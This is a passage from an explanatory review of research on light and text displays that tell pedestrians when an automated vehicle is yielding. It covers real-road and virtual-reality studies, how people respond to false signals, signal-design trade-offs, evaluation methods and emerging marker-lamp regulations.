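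The same averages fit a simpler explanation: people reacted to the light and took about two seconds to start walking. In the individual results for late braking, seven of the 43 participants (16%) set off after the light began to pulse but before the van began to slow, so they can't have been waiting for the braking to confirm the signal. At an ordinary walking speed, they would still have been on the road when the van arrived if it hadn't slowed.

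This is the clearest evidence from a real vehicle that some people act on a display without checking it. But the researchers had explained the light, demonstrated it in practice trials and asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van intended to yield. The van also always yielded when the light pulsed. The 16% were trained people following a reliable signal on a test track, and some of them might have stepped back if the van had not slowed.

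Trust in the van averaged 5.53 out of 7 with the pulsing light and 4.74 with the steady one. According to the abstract, the pulsing light was also more trustworthy than no light, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants trusted the van more when the pulsing and braking began together (5.84) than when the braking came later (5.23). They seem to have noticed the delay, even though it didn't make them cross later.

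People rated the van's behaviour as less safe with the steady light than with no light (4.42 compared with 4.88). Lau and colleagues suggest that participants expected the light to start pulsing. If so, once people know that other lights signal yielding, a light that shows only that a vehicle is automated may make them doubt that it will yield.

### Gentle and harder braking at a real crosswalk

Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, used a car that actually drove itself. The 32 participants crossed at a marked crosswalk on a university campus near Madrid. Each stood with their back to the road until a researcher told them to turn around and walk. The car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point.

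In half of the main trials, a strip on the bumper glowed red while the car cruised and turned green when it began to brake. Participants had been told that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was "acting accordingly", not that it would stop. In a first trial, the car drove through without stopping so that participants wouldn't assume it always yielded.

After each trial, participants rated their confidence that the car would stop and yield. The averages below, out of 7, come from the published counts of answers.

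| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking (from 40 m) | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Harder braking (from 20 m) | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The display significantly raised people's confidence with both kinds of braking, but it led them to enter the car's lane earlier only when the car braked gently. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the danger people perceived in the car's motion outweighed the information from the display. Questionnaires alone may therefore mislead designers, because people can report more confidence in a car without crossing any sooner.

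Timing may explain part of the result. The green light came on when the car started braking, and the car was twice as far away at that point in the gentle-braking trials as in the harder-braking ones. It then took 9.6 seconds to stop, compared with 4.8 seconds, so the display could save participants much more waiting time.

The labels for braking also differ so much between studies that "gentle" and "aggressive" can mislead. The next table compares three studies with real vehicles, including the earlier study by Dey and colleagues, in which participants moved a slider instead of crossing.

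| Study and its label for the braking | Braking rate (m/s²) | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Izquierdo and colleagues, gentle | 0.86 | Earlier crossing |
| Izquierdo and colleagues, aggressive | 1.73 | No detectable change in crossing |
| Lau and colleagues, early | 1.73 | Crossing 1.1 s earlier |
| Lau and colleagues, late | 2.77 | Crossing 0.9 s earlier |
| Dey and colleagues, gentle | 2.4 | Greater willingness to cross |
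| Dey and colleagues, aggressive | 5.17 | Little effect on willingness |

The "aggressive" car in Spain braked more gently than the "gentle" car in the study by Dey and colleagues. The Spanish test car also slowed from the same speed and at the same rate as the early-braking van in Braunschweig, where the display saved more than a second. So the braking rate alone can't explain why the display had no detectable effect in Spain.

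Participants in Spain had priority at a marked crosswalk and had received a vaguer explanation of the light. Those in Braunschweig had no right of way and had been told to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield. Any of these differences could have made the display matter more in Braunschweig. The Spanish trial could also have missed a small effect, since it had only 32 participants.

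### The same crosswalk in virtual reality

Simulator and road studies are hard to compare because they usually involve different people, cars and streets. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, avoided much of this problem by building a virtual copy of a real crosswalk at the same university. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 took part. The car, its light and its two braking patterns were nearly the same as in the trial by Izquierdo and colleagues, so the real-world half of the study does not independently confirm that trial.

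Without a display, people were more cautious in virtual reality than at the real crosswalk. They waited until the car was significantly closer before deciding to cross, and they felt less safe. With the display on, the car's distance when they decided did not differ significantly between the real and virtual crosswalks.

The display led people to cross earlier in both settings when the car braked gently, but only in virtual reality when it braked harder. Virtual reality studies may therefore exaggerate how much time a display saves, mainly because people who see no display hesitate more than they would on a street. This would help explain why the benefits of displays are clearer in virtual reality than in tests with physical prototypes.

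The researchers found an effect in one setting but not the other, which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison of the two effects. Half of the participants had never worn a headset, so some of their caution may have come from the unfamiliar equipment. Participants also thought the virtual light helped them more, perhaps because it was easier to see.

People also looked at the car for longer in virtual reality, especially while crossing. Someone who keeps watching the car is more likely to notice that it isn't slowing. Headset experiments could therefore underestimate how many people on a real street would fail to notice that a signal is false, even if they overestimate how much time truthful displays save.

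### Drivers disguised as seats

Researchers can make people behave more naturally by concealing what they are testing. In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), Loew and colleagues told 30 people they were helping to test the accuracy of GPS tracking. While walking a set route on university premises in Munich, the participants repeatedly met a BMW whose driver and co-driver sat under seat covers. The car approached at 20 km/h and stopped for them every time.

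With a slow pulsing light band, participants stepped out 1.41 seconds after braking began, compared with 2.30 seconds with no display. This 0.9-second difference is close to the result from Braunschweig. A smaller segment of light that followed the pedestrian's position did not significantly reduce the time.

The published distances imply that the car stopped within three metres, in just over a second. If they are right, the average participant set off after the car had stopped, even with the light. But the researchers say they slowed the car with regenerative braking, which normally isn't strong enough to stop an electric car that quickly. The car's exact position when participants took their first step is therefore uncertain.

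The study can't show which participants checked the light against the car's motion, because the light and the braking started together and the car always stopped. Of the 21 participants who said they had felt adequately informed about what the car would do, 16 mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned a display. By then, each participant had met the car up to 12 times and could have learned that it always yielded.

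Pedestrians who have not signed up for an experiment pay less attention to displays. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus with the driver hidden in a seat costume. They filmed 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The car had either no display or one of three designs: a cartoon face with the message "I am giving way", an abstract moving eye, or a car symbol with the words "Giving way".

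Of the 64 people who answered a survey, 43 had been waiting to cross. Only 17 of these had noticed the display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked what information mattered most in their decision, 25 respondents named the car's speed, 18 its distance and 10 the display. The researchers had especially sought out people who reacted visibly to the car, so the share of all pedestrians who noticed the display may have been even lower.

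The Nottingham displays did not make crossings faster. People took 8.5 seconds to cross in front of the cartoon face, compared with 7.6 seconds with no display, and looked at the car for about a second longer when it showed the face. Some stopped to photograph it. The novelty would probably wear off, so these figures are a poor guide to a street where such displays are common.

The car yielded to everyone, so no pedestrian saw a false yield signal. People managed easily without the display. Of the 99 pedestrians filmed with it off, only one crossed behind the car.

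### How people manage without a display

Other studies with hidden drivers have found the same. For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore and colleagues sent an apparently driverless car without a display into everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others didn't notice anything unusual, but all of them crossed in front of the car. A companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), reports that they did so "with little hesitation".

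These results challenge the idea that people will not cross if they cannot see a driver's face. The researchers did not compare the car with one that had a display, so the results do not show that displays are useless. Pedestrians who crossed willingly might still have crossed a second earlier with a light. Moore (2019), in *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*, also notes that the work did not cover every crossing situation. A car that stops at a crosswalk gives much clearer evidence that it is yielding than one that creeps forward where nobody has priority.

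According to Loew and colleagues, a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues with a hidden driver suggested that people used only the vehicle's movement to decide whether to cross, but still wanted a clear signal that it had detected them. That may be a good reason to provide a display, but we can't predict from it how people will use one.

### Displays on robotaxis now in service

Robotaxis could provide far more encounters to study than any experiment. Waymo's cars already signal yielding on a roof display. There appear to be no published data on how often pedestrians notice, follow or ignore it, and no public reports of a pedestrian stepping in front of a robotaxi because its display wrongly signalled yielding.

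The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. To identify such a case, an investigator would need to know what the display was showing, whether the pedestrian saw it and whether they would have stepped out anyway. An ordinary account of a collision or near miss may include none of these details.

The available accounts concern the cars' driving more than their displays. Fowler, for example, recorded Waymo cars in San Francisco that failed to stop for him. Izquierdo and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Brown and colleagues, who found unclear communication with pedestrians in public videos of self-driving cars. In some cases, passengers had to apologise for the car's behaviour. These accounts suggest that a real car's motion can be harder to interpret than the smooth, constant braking in most experiments, which would also make it harder to check a signal against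 that motion.

### What simulators distort

Several features of simulator experiments probably make people follow a display more than they would on a street. A collision does no harm, and participants have little else to look at. Their task is usually to cross a road, and they have often read beforehand what the light means. In Nottingham, by contrast, more than half of those waiting to cross had not noticed the display when they decided whether to go.

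Other features of the experiments probably have the opposite effect. Participants are paying full attention, which helps them notice a light but also helps them notice that a car isn't slowing. People in headsets watch the car for longer and are more hesitant without a display. They also see the signal for only an hour or so, whereas a resident could see it work correctly for years and gradually stop checking whether the car is braking.

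The 36% of participants who were on the road in the first Leeds failure trial may therefore be too high or too low an estimate for real traffic.

Using a real car removes only some of these distortions. Participants in Braunschweig were as well trained as those in most simulators, and the researchers had told them that an unseen supervisor in the van would intervene in an emergency. Participants in Spain knew a backup driver would step in to prevent an accident. People who believe someone will protect them may take risks they would avoid with an empty robotaxi.

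### Why false signals are hard to test on a road

To find out whether people follow a false signal, researchers have to let them believe it and then give them a chance to step in front of a moving car, which is the most informative response but also the most dangerous.

Suppose a researcher repeated the Leeds failure trial with a real car travelling at 48 km/h. The false light comes on when the car is 38 metres away, and the participant steps out a second later, when it is about 25 metres away. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 26 metres to stop, so the car would reach the participant's path before stopping.

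At 30 km/h, the same driver would need only about 13 metres to stop. But the test would still depend on the driver immediately noticing each time a participant stepped into the road, and a participant who hesitated first could leave too little room to stop. If the driver braked early to be safe, the car's motion would begin to match the false signal.

Warning participants makes the test safer but can bias the result. Lau and colleagues told participants beforehand that the van would not always stop, so that nobody would step out in the two trials where it drove past. Nobody did, but the light was off in those trials. A similar warning that the light might be wrong would prompt participants to check it, and the test is meant to find out whether they check without prompting.

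Testing false signals on a public road also raises a problem of consent. The pedestrians in Nottingham did not know they were part of a study, and the university's ethics committee approved this for a car that gave way to everyone. A false signal would expose passers-by, including children and people who can't step back quickly, to a danger they had not agreed to.

The late-braking trials in Braunschweig are a safer alternative. The researchers turned on the van's yield light shortly before the van slowed, which let them see who moved without waiting for it to brake. The van still stopped for everyone, so the trials can't show how many of those people would have noticed in time if it hadn't.

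## How should signals be designed so that people can check them?

A pedestrian can check a yield signal only if they can compare it with the car's motion before they start to cross. Designers can affect this through the light's timing, the car's braking, the logic that controls the light and the message it carries.

### When the light should come on

A yield signal saves pedestrians the most time when it appears before the car brakes. De Winter and Dodou (2022) illustrate this in *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* with a virtual reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019). Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always began to brake 35 metres away, and its display changed to a yield message at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a display than without one, and the gain was largest when the message appeared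 at 50 metres.

At 50 km/h, a car covers the 15 metres between that early message and the start of braking in about 1.1 seconds. During that time, a true signal looks the same as a false one. The table shows the trade-off for the car in the earlier example, which starts braking from 48 km/h at 43 metres from the pedestrian and stops 3 metres short.

| Light comes on | Distance at that moment (m) | Speed lost after watching the light for 1 s (km/h) | Speed lost after 2 s (km/h) | Time from light to full stop (s) |
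|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before braking | 56.4 | 0 | 8 | 7.0 |
| As braking starts | 43.0 | 8 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 1 s after braking starts | 30.7 | 16 | 24 | 5.0 |

Starting the light when the car starts braking looks like the best compromise. An earlier light could save one more second, but with this timing a pedestrian who watches the car for two seconds can see it lose a third of its speed. The timing lets people check the signal but doesn't ensure that they do. At Leeds in 2020, the first false signal misled people who were used to a late light about as often as people who were used to an early one.

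Designers can also present the message in stages. In the 2024 experiment on linked displays, Tran and colleagues had a light band start to sweep inwards when the car braked, and the car projected a crossing onto the road only after it had stopped. The French car that showed "Please Cross" only when stationary worked in a similar way. Staging delays the strongest invitation until a mistake is least likely. The drawback is that the invitation comes too late to reduce the time the pedestrian spends watching the car slow down, and the pedestrian still has to trust that the car will not move off.

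### Braking that people can read

A car can also make its motion easier to read. The next table compares three ways for the same car to stop 3 metres short of the pedestrian. In the second way, the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² for one second and then at about half that rate.

| Braking | Speed when 30 m away (km/h) | Time spent braking by then (s) | Time from 63 m away to full stop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
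| Steady, from 43 m | 40 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Hard then gentle, from 43 m | 35 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Gentle, from 63 m | 32 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

Braking early gives the pedestrian almost three times as long to see the car slow before it is 30 metres away, and delays the passenger by about 1.5 seconds. This fits the Leeds finding that people recognised yielding more readily when the car braked from the start. But gentle braking is ambiguous. The car in the third row slows at about 1.5 metres per second squared, almost exactly the rate of the queueing car that hit people in the 2024 headset experiment.

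Braking hard at first makes it clearer that the car is yielding. The rate of change of tau starts at −0.16, compared with −0.46 for steady braking, so the car is plainly slowing more than it needs to. When the car eases off a second later, the figure drops to about −0.45, and a pedestrian might think the car is no longer yielding. Viewers in the Hunan study had doubts about a car whose braking changed partway, although that car went from mild to aggressive braking. Passengers may also dislike the jolt.

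Some researchers have tried less natural movements. De Winter and Dodou describe a study by Sripada and colleagues (2021) in which 1,104 people watched animations of a car that moved sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. Moving towards the pedestrian made people expect the car to stop, but the effect was small and few understood the movement as a message. Many thought the car was avoiding the pedestrian or that something had gone wrong. People have to be taught what an invented movement means, just as they do with a light, so it lacks the main advantage of ordinary braking, which they already understand.

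### Linking the light to the brakes

In the Leeds failure trials, the light came on although the car was not slowing. A car can prevent most errors of this kind by lighting the signal only when it measures its own braking. The following design is an illustration, not a description of any existing car. The yield light is on only while all of these conditions hold:

- The software plans to yield to a pedestrian it has detected.
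- The wheel-speed sensors and a separate accelerometer both measure braking.
- At the measured speed and braking rate, the car will stop before it reaches any pedestrian it has detected near its path.

Here is how the design would work for the car that brakes steadily from 43 metres, if nothing goes wrong.

| Time from start of braking (s) | Distance (m) | Event | Yield light |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.7 | The software detects the pedestrian and decides to yield | Off |
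| 0 | 43.0 | The car starts braking | Off |
| 0.3 | 39.1 | Both sensors confirm the braking | On |
| 6.0 | 3.0 | The car stops | On |
| About 10 | 3.0 | The pedestrian has cleared the lane | Off |
| About 11 | 3.0 | The car moves off | Off |

Suppose the wheels lock on an icy road. The wheel-speed sensors register a very quick stop while the car slides on at almost full speed. A light that depended on the brake command or on those sensors alone would come on, and the pedestrian would face the same contradiction as in a failure trial. With this design, the light stays off because the accelerometer shows that the car has barely slowed, which conflicts with the wheel-speed reading.

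Ice is more dangerous if the car meets it later in its braking. After two seconds of braking, the car is 20.7 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 32 km/h with its yield light on. If it then slides, slowing by only 1 metre per second squared, it will reach the pedestrian in about 2.7 seconds. The light goes off at once, but a pedestrian who has already stepped out may be looking at the far kerb and miss the change, so the car would need to sound its horn as well.

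The car should handle a late change of plan differently, because it can still stop. Suppose the pedestrian seems to turn away after two seconds and the car no longer needs to yield. If it released its brakes immediately, it would arrive in 2.3 seconds, but anyone who had just stepped out would need about 3 seconds to cross the lane. The car should therefore first check that nobody is on the road or moving towards it. It should then switch off the light and brake for another second, which brings it to 24 km/h at 12.9 metres. At that speed, it can stop in under 5 metres with firm braking if the pedestrian turns back. If someone has already stepped out, the car should keep yielding.

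The false signals in the simulator experiments were wrong from the start, so those experiments do not show how quickly people notice when a car withdraws a signal. Pedestrians may be more likely to notice a light that comes on than one that goes off.

The design has two drawbacks. It delays the light by about 0.3 seconds and rules out any signal before braking. It also makes the light and the braking less independent as evidence, as happened in the queueing experiment. Most of the remaining errors would occur when the car is slowing for somebody else, because the software can't account for a pedestrian it has missed when it decides whether to light the signal.

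### State, intent or instruction?

A state message such as "I am braking" is the easiest to check, but in Eisele and colleagues' experiment it misled people when the car braked for another reason. An intent message can show pedestrians why the car is braking. The design above combines these advantages because the light means "I am yielding" but cannot come on unless the car is braking.

An instruction such as "Walk" is the hardest message to check, because the pedestrian would have to verify that every lane is safe. De Winter and Dodou report that human-factors experts and the standards body ISO advise against instructions, because the wrong pedestrian might follow one or another vehicle might arrive at the same time. The argument for instructions is that pedestrian traffic lights already give them and are easy to understand. But a traffic light normally controls all the traffic at a crossing,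 whereas a car controls only itself.

The wording of text signals also matters. People have misunderstood "GO", which could describe either what the car will do or what the pedestrian should do. In *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022) found that some messages were unconvincing, slow to read and open to different interpretations, and recommended avoiding them. Spanish speakers found Spanish messages more compelling than English ones. Unlike a light, text also requires people to look directly at it.

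### Signalling that the car will not yield

A car could also signal when it is going to drive on. The 2022 video study *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* found that explicit and implied messages both worked better than no display, and found no significant difference between the two in ambiguous situations. Participants tended to prefer a car that always showed its intention explicitly, as long as the yielding and non-yielding messages looked clearly different.

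With only 25 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. It also measured decisions about videos, and it did not test how people respond when the displays fail.

An explicit "not yielding" message would make a dark display less ambiguous, because the pedestrian would know that the display was off, broken or missing and could rely on the car's motion. A false "not yielding" signal usually causes only a delay, so it is also a safer error than a false "yielding" signal. However, every car in a busy street would be signalling all the time, and most signals would be irrelevant to any particular pedestrian.

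### Showing whom the signal is for

No design has solved this problem. In Munich, the segment of light that followed the pedestrian did not significantly shorten the wait. Tran and colleagues linked the cars' displays so that only one car would project a crossing and pedestrians would have a single source of information, but this did not reduce collisions in their experiment.

A car could instead show where it will stop, for example by projecting a line onto the road. Pedestrians could then see which side of the line they were on and check whether the car was slowing enough to stop there. In the German shared-space experiment, augmented-reality glasses that showed such a line saved more time than a light band. A projected line would not require glasses, but it might be hard to see in bright sunlight or from the side.

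Another approach is for the car to answer the pedestrian. De Winter and Dodou describe an experiment by Epke and colleagues (2021) in which participants who gestured to a simulated car stopped gesturing sooner when it replied "I SEE YOU". People can probably tell more easily that a reply is meant for them when it follows their own gesture, unless two people gesture at once. But the reply confirms only that the car has detected someone, so the pedestrian still has to check whether the car slows.

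### The price of familiarity

People understand familiar signals faster, but they also bring expectations from other settings. Flashing headlights saved the most time in the 2022 Leeds experiment and led to the most collisions in the 2024 queueing experiment. British pedestrians usually take flashing headlights as an invitation to go, so an automated car that flashes whenever it brakes can give that signal without giving way.

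A front brake light has less of this history at the front of a car, and people can easily learn its meaning from the lights at the back. Monzel and colleagues (2021), whose work De Winter and Dodou summarise, fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff who answered questions reported good experiences more often than bad ones, averaging 3.35 and 1.99 on a five-point frequency scale.

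In one version of the idea, the light gets brighter as the car brakes harder. This could help with the queueing problem, because the yielding car braked about 60% harder than the one joining the queue. But brightness also varies with distance and daylight, so a pedestrian who saw only one car would have little to compare it with. A plain front brake light is still a state message, and it would come on whether the car was braking for a queue or for a pedestrian.

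People in a hurry may also forget what they have learned about a new signal. De Winter and Dodou raise the possibility that pedestrians under stress return to the meaning that seems intuitive. Designers should therefore avoid a signal whose intuitive meaning is more dangerous than its official one. The red crossing in the experiment by Tran and colleagues had the opposite problem, since it stopped some people it was meant only to caution.

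### Are displays needed at all?

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against displays and five in favour. The main argument against them is that pedestrians already manage by watching how vehicles move. If drivers' faces and gestures matter as little as studies of ordinary traffic suggest, an automated car that drives clearly may not need a display. Pedestrians also need no training to read a car's motion, and manufacturers don't have to agree on it. Most importantly, braking makes it safe to cross, and a light can fail independently of the braking.

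The critics also point out that researchers cannot agree on a design. A survey counted 70 concepts by mid-2019, and De Winter and Dodou mention the possibility that the field reflects designers' creativity more than a real problem. The critics also object that displays can distract or confuse people, or lead them to rely too much on a signal. Displays may also have no effect in busy traffic. When Cefkin and colleagues (2019) tested a light strip on a city street, pedestrians often failed to notice it.

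Supporters reply that a display can do more than replace a driver's wave, because it can show an automated car's plan before the car's motion reveals it. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance" and cite the early message in De Clercq and colleagues' experiment as evidence. This is the best argument for displays as a way to save time, but the benefit is greatest before the car brakes, when pedestrians have no braking to check the message against.

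Another reply is that people misread motion. In Habibovic and Davidsson's (2012) study of European intersection crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation in 36 of 56 cases. Some wrongly thought the driver had seen them. These crashes show that watching the vehicle is not always enough, but they don't show that a display would have prevented them. Someone who wrongly assumes that a driver has seen them could just as easily assume that a light is for them. De Winter and Dodou suggest that cars could signal their turns earlier, or detect people more reliably and slow down, which requires no display.

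Supporters also argue that eye contact matters more than critics think. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), a driver's eye contact had no effect when the car was far away, but it made people much more willing to cross when the car was slowing or waiting. People still did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver was looking at them. They used eye contact in addition to the car's motion, and a well-designed display should work the same way.

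People also like displays. Of the 28 participants in De Clercq and colleagues' experiment, 23 ranked the car without one last. After meeting an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, 17 of 30 people told Forke and colleagues (2021) that external communication was necessary, 8 called it helpful and 5 unnecessary. However, 14 of the 30 said it had made no difference to how well they understood or could predict the shuttle. This popularity gives manufacturers a reason to fit displays, but it isn't evidence that displays make crossing safer.

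Finally, displays can show other information, such as whether the car is driving itself or has detected a pedestrian. One proposal is for a parked car to warn people about an approaching vehicle that they cannot see. A pedestrian cannot check such a message, so it matters how the message can be wrong. A false warning delays someone by a few seconds, but a false all-clear could lead them into the path of a hidden car.

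When a car brakes early for a marked crosswalk, a display gives pedestrians perhaps a second more notice and adds a new source of error. The case for a display is stronger when the car is stationary or creeping, or when it is slowing for a reason the pedestrian can't see.

### How to evaluate a display

Researchers have started to look for a common way to compare the many signal designs. In *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026) propose 223 questions in seven categories: standardisation, cost, accessibility, ease of understanding, range of information, position on the car and readability. Each category gets a score from 0 to 10, and the scores are combined using adjustable weights into a total out of 70.

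They tried the method on four displays from De Clercq and colleagues' experiment and on motion alone. Motion scored 10 for ease of standardisation, because they set the scale that way. Front brake lights scored 9.63, a smile on the bumper 8.52, text 7.41 and a sweeping light bar with extra lamps 5.93. The cost estimates are rougher. They priced the bumper screens at about $4,600, based on an advertising sign for a taxi roof, and a pair of brake lights at about $40. A carmaker building screens into new cars would probably pay much less. They concluded that the best approach may combine deliberately designed vehicle motion with well-placed text.

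None of the seven categories covers how people respond when a display is wrong. The measure of understanding is the share of the encounter during which the observer reacts as the designer intended, such as by feeling safe to cross when the car signals that it is yielding. A display could therefore score lower if people check the signal by waiting to see the car slow than if they trust the light immediately.

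A test of checking could use the following trials, after every participant has seen the same number of truthful signals.

| Trial | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Car drives on without a signal | How many people step out anyway |
| Car yields, with and without the signal | Time the signal saves |
| Signal comes on a second before the car brakes | How many people step out before there is any braking to see |
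| Car drives on with a false yield signal | How many people it misleads, and how many step back in time |
| Car brakes for a queue, and its own software controls the display | Whether people take the braking as yielding |

To compare displays fairly, researchers have to allow for people who would have stepped out without any signal. If f is the share who step out with the false signal and b the share who do so without one, then the share misled, among those who would otherwise have stayed on the kerb, is:

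(f − b) ÷ (1 − b)

For the first failure at Leeds in 2020, b was close to zero, so the result is about 36%. In the 2026 experiment, b was about 14%, and the estimated effect of the false light implies that f was about 22%. That gives a result of roughly 9%, with a margin of error from below zero to about 35%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies measured different outcomes.

None of the five people tested in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues stepped out, but at 95% confidence the true share who would do so could still be as high as 45%. That margin is too wide to be any use for approving a product. In larger tests where nobody steps out, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of people tested. To show that a false signal misleads fewer than 1% of people, a manufacturer would therefore need about 300 participants and no failures, counting only each person's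 first false signal.

A display should also have to pass this test, rather than have the result added as an eighth score. In a weighted total, a display that misled many people could still score well by being cheap and easy to read in the rain.

### Rules and standards

Regulators have so far concentrated on a simpler lamp, which shows only that a car is driving itself. SAE, an engineering society, has a standard for these "marker lamps", J3134, which it was reviewing in October 2025. ISO's document on external signals, ISO 23049, dates from 2018. De Winter and Dodou point out that it calls for signals that are "distinct and salient yet not distractive" without explaining how to achieve this, and that it offers almost no guidance on what they should look like.

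A working party on lighting at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, is considering a new regulation for marker lamps. In October 2025, its chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association supported lamps that all road users, including pedestrians, could see from every side, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026) reports that the working party decided in April 2026 to continue the technical discussions.

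In June, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from an international group of lighting experts, required turquoise lamps at the front and rear. By 7 September, the group's revised draft, also called *ADS marker lamps* (2026), set requirements only for vehicles fitted with the lamps and tentatively let countries ban them. A separate proposal of the same date, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would require the lamps to stay lit without flashing or changing brightness, except to dim at night.

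In June 2026, UNECE adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But a UNECE status report from the same month, GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), still listed marker lamps as unfinished work.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced a proposal on 23 October 2026 to allow cyan marker lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). The lamps would be optional for manufacturers. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a car fitted with them would need four to eight, which would shine steadily and switch on and off together, and that it could have no other cyan lights along its body.

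In China, by contrast, the industry ministry reportedly ordered carmakers in the summer of 2026 to stop fitting turquoise lights to passenger cars (Carscoops, *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal*, 2026). The national lighting standard, GB 4785, permits only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that some of the lights were too bright or at eye level.

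These rules create a problem for the slow pulsing cyan light band, the design researchers have tested most thoroughly. If steady cyan comes to mean "this car is driving itself", a pedestrian could mistake it for a yield signal in the same colour, and the American and UNECE proposals would not allow a marker lamp to pulse to show the difference. A yield signal would probably need another colour. White would fit the Chinese list, and the bright band at Leeds in 2020 was white, but cars already have white headlights and daytime running lights.
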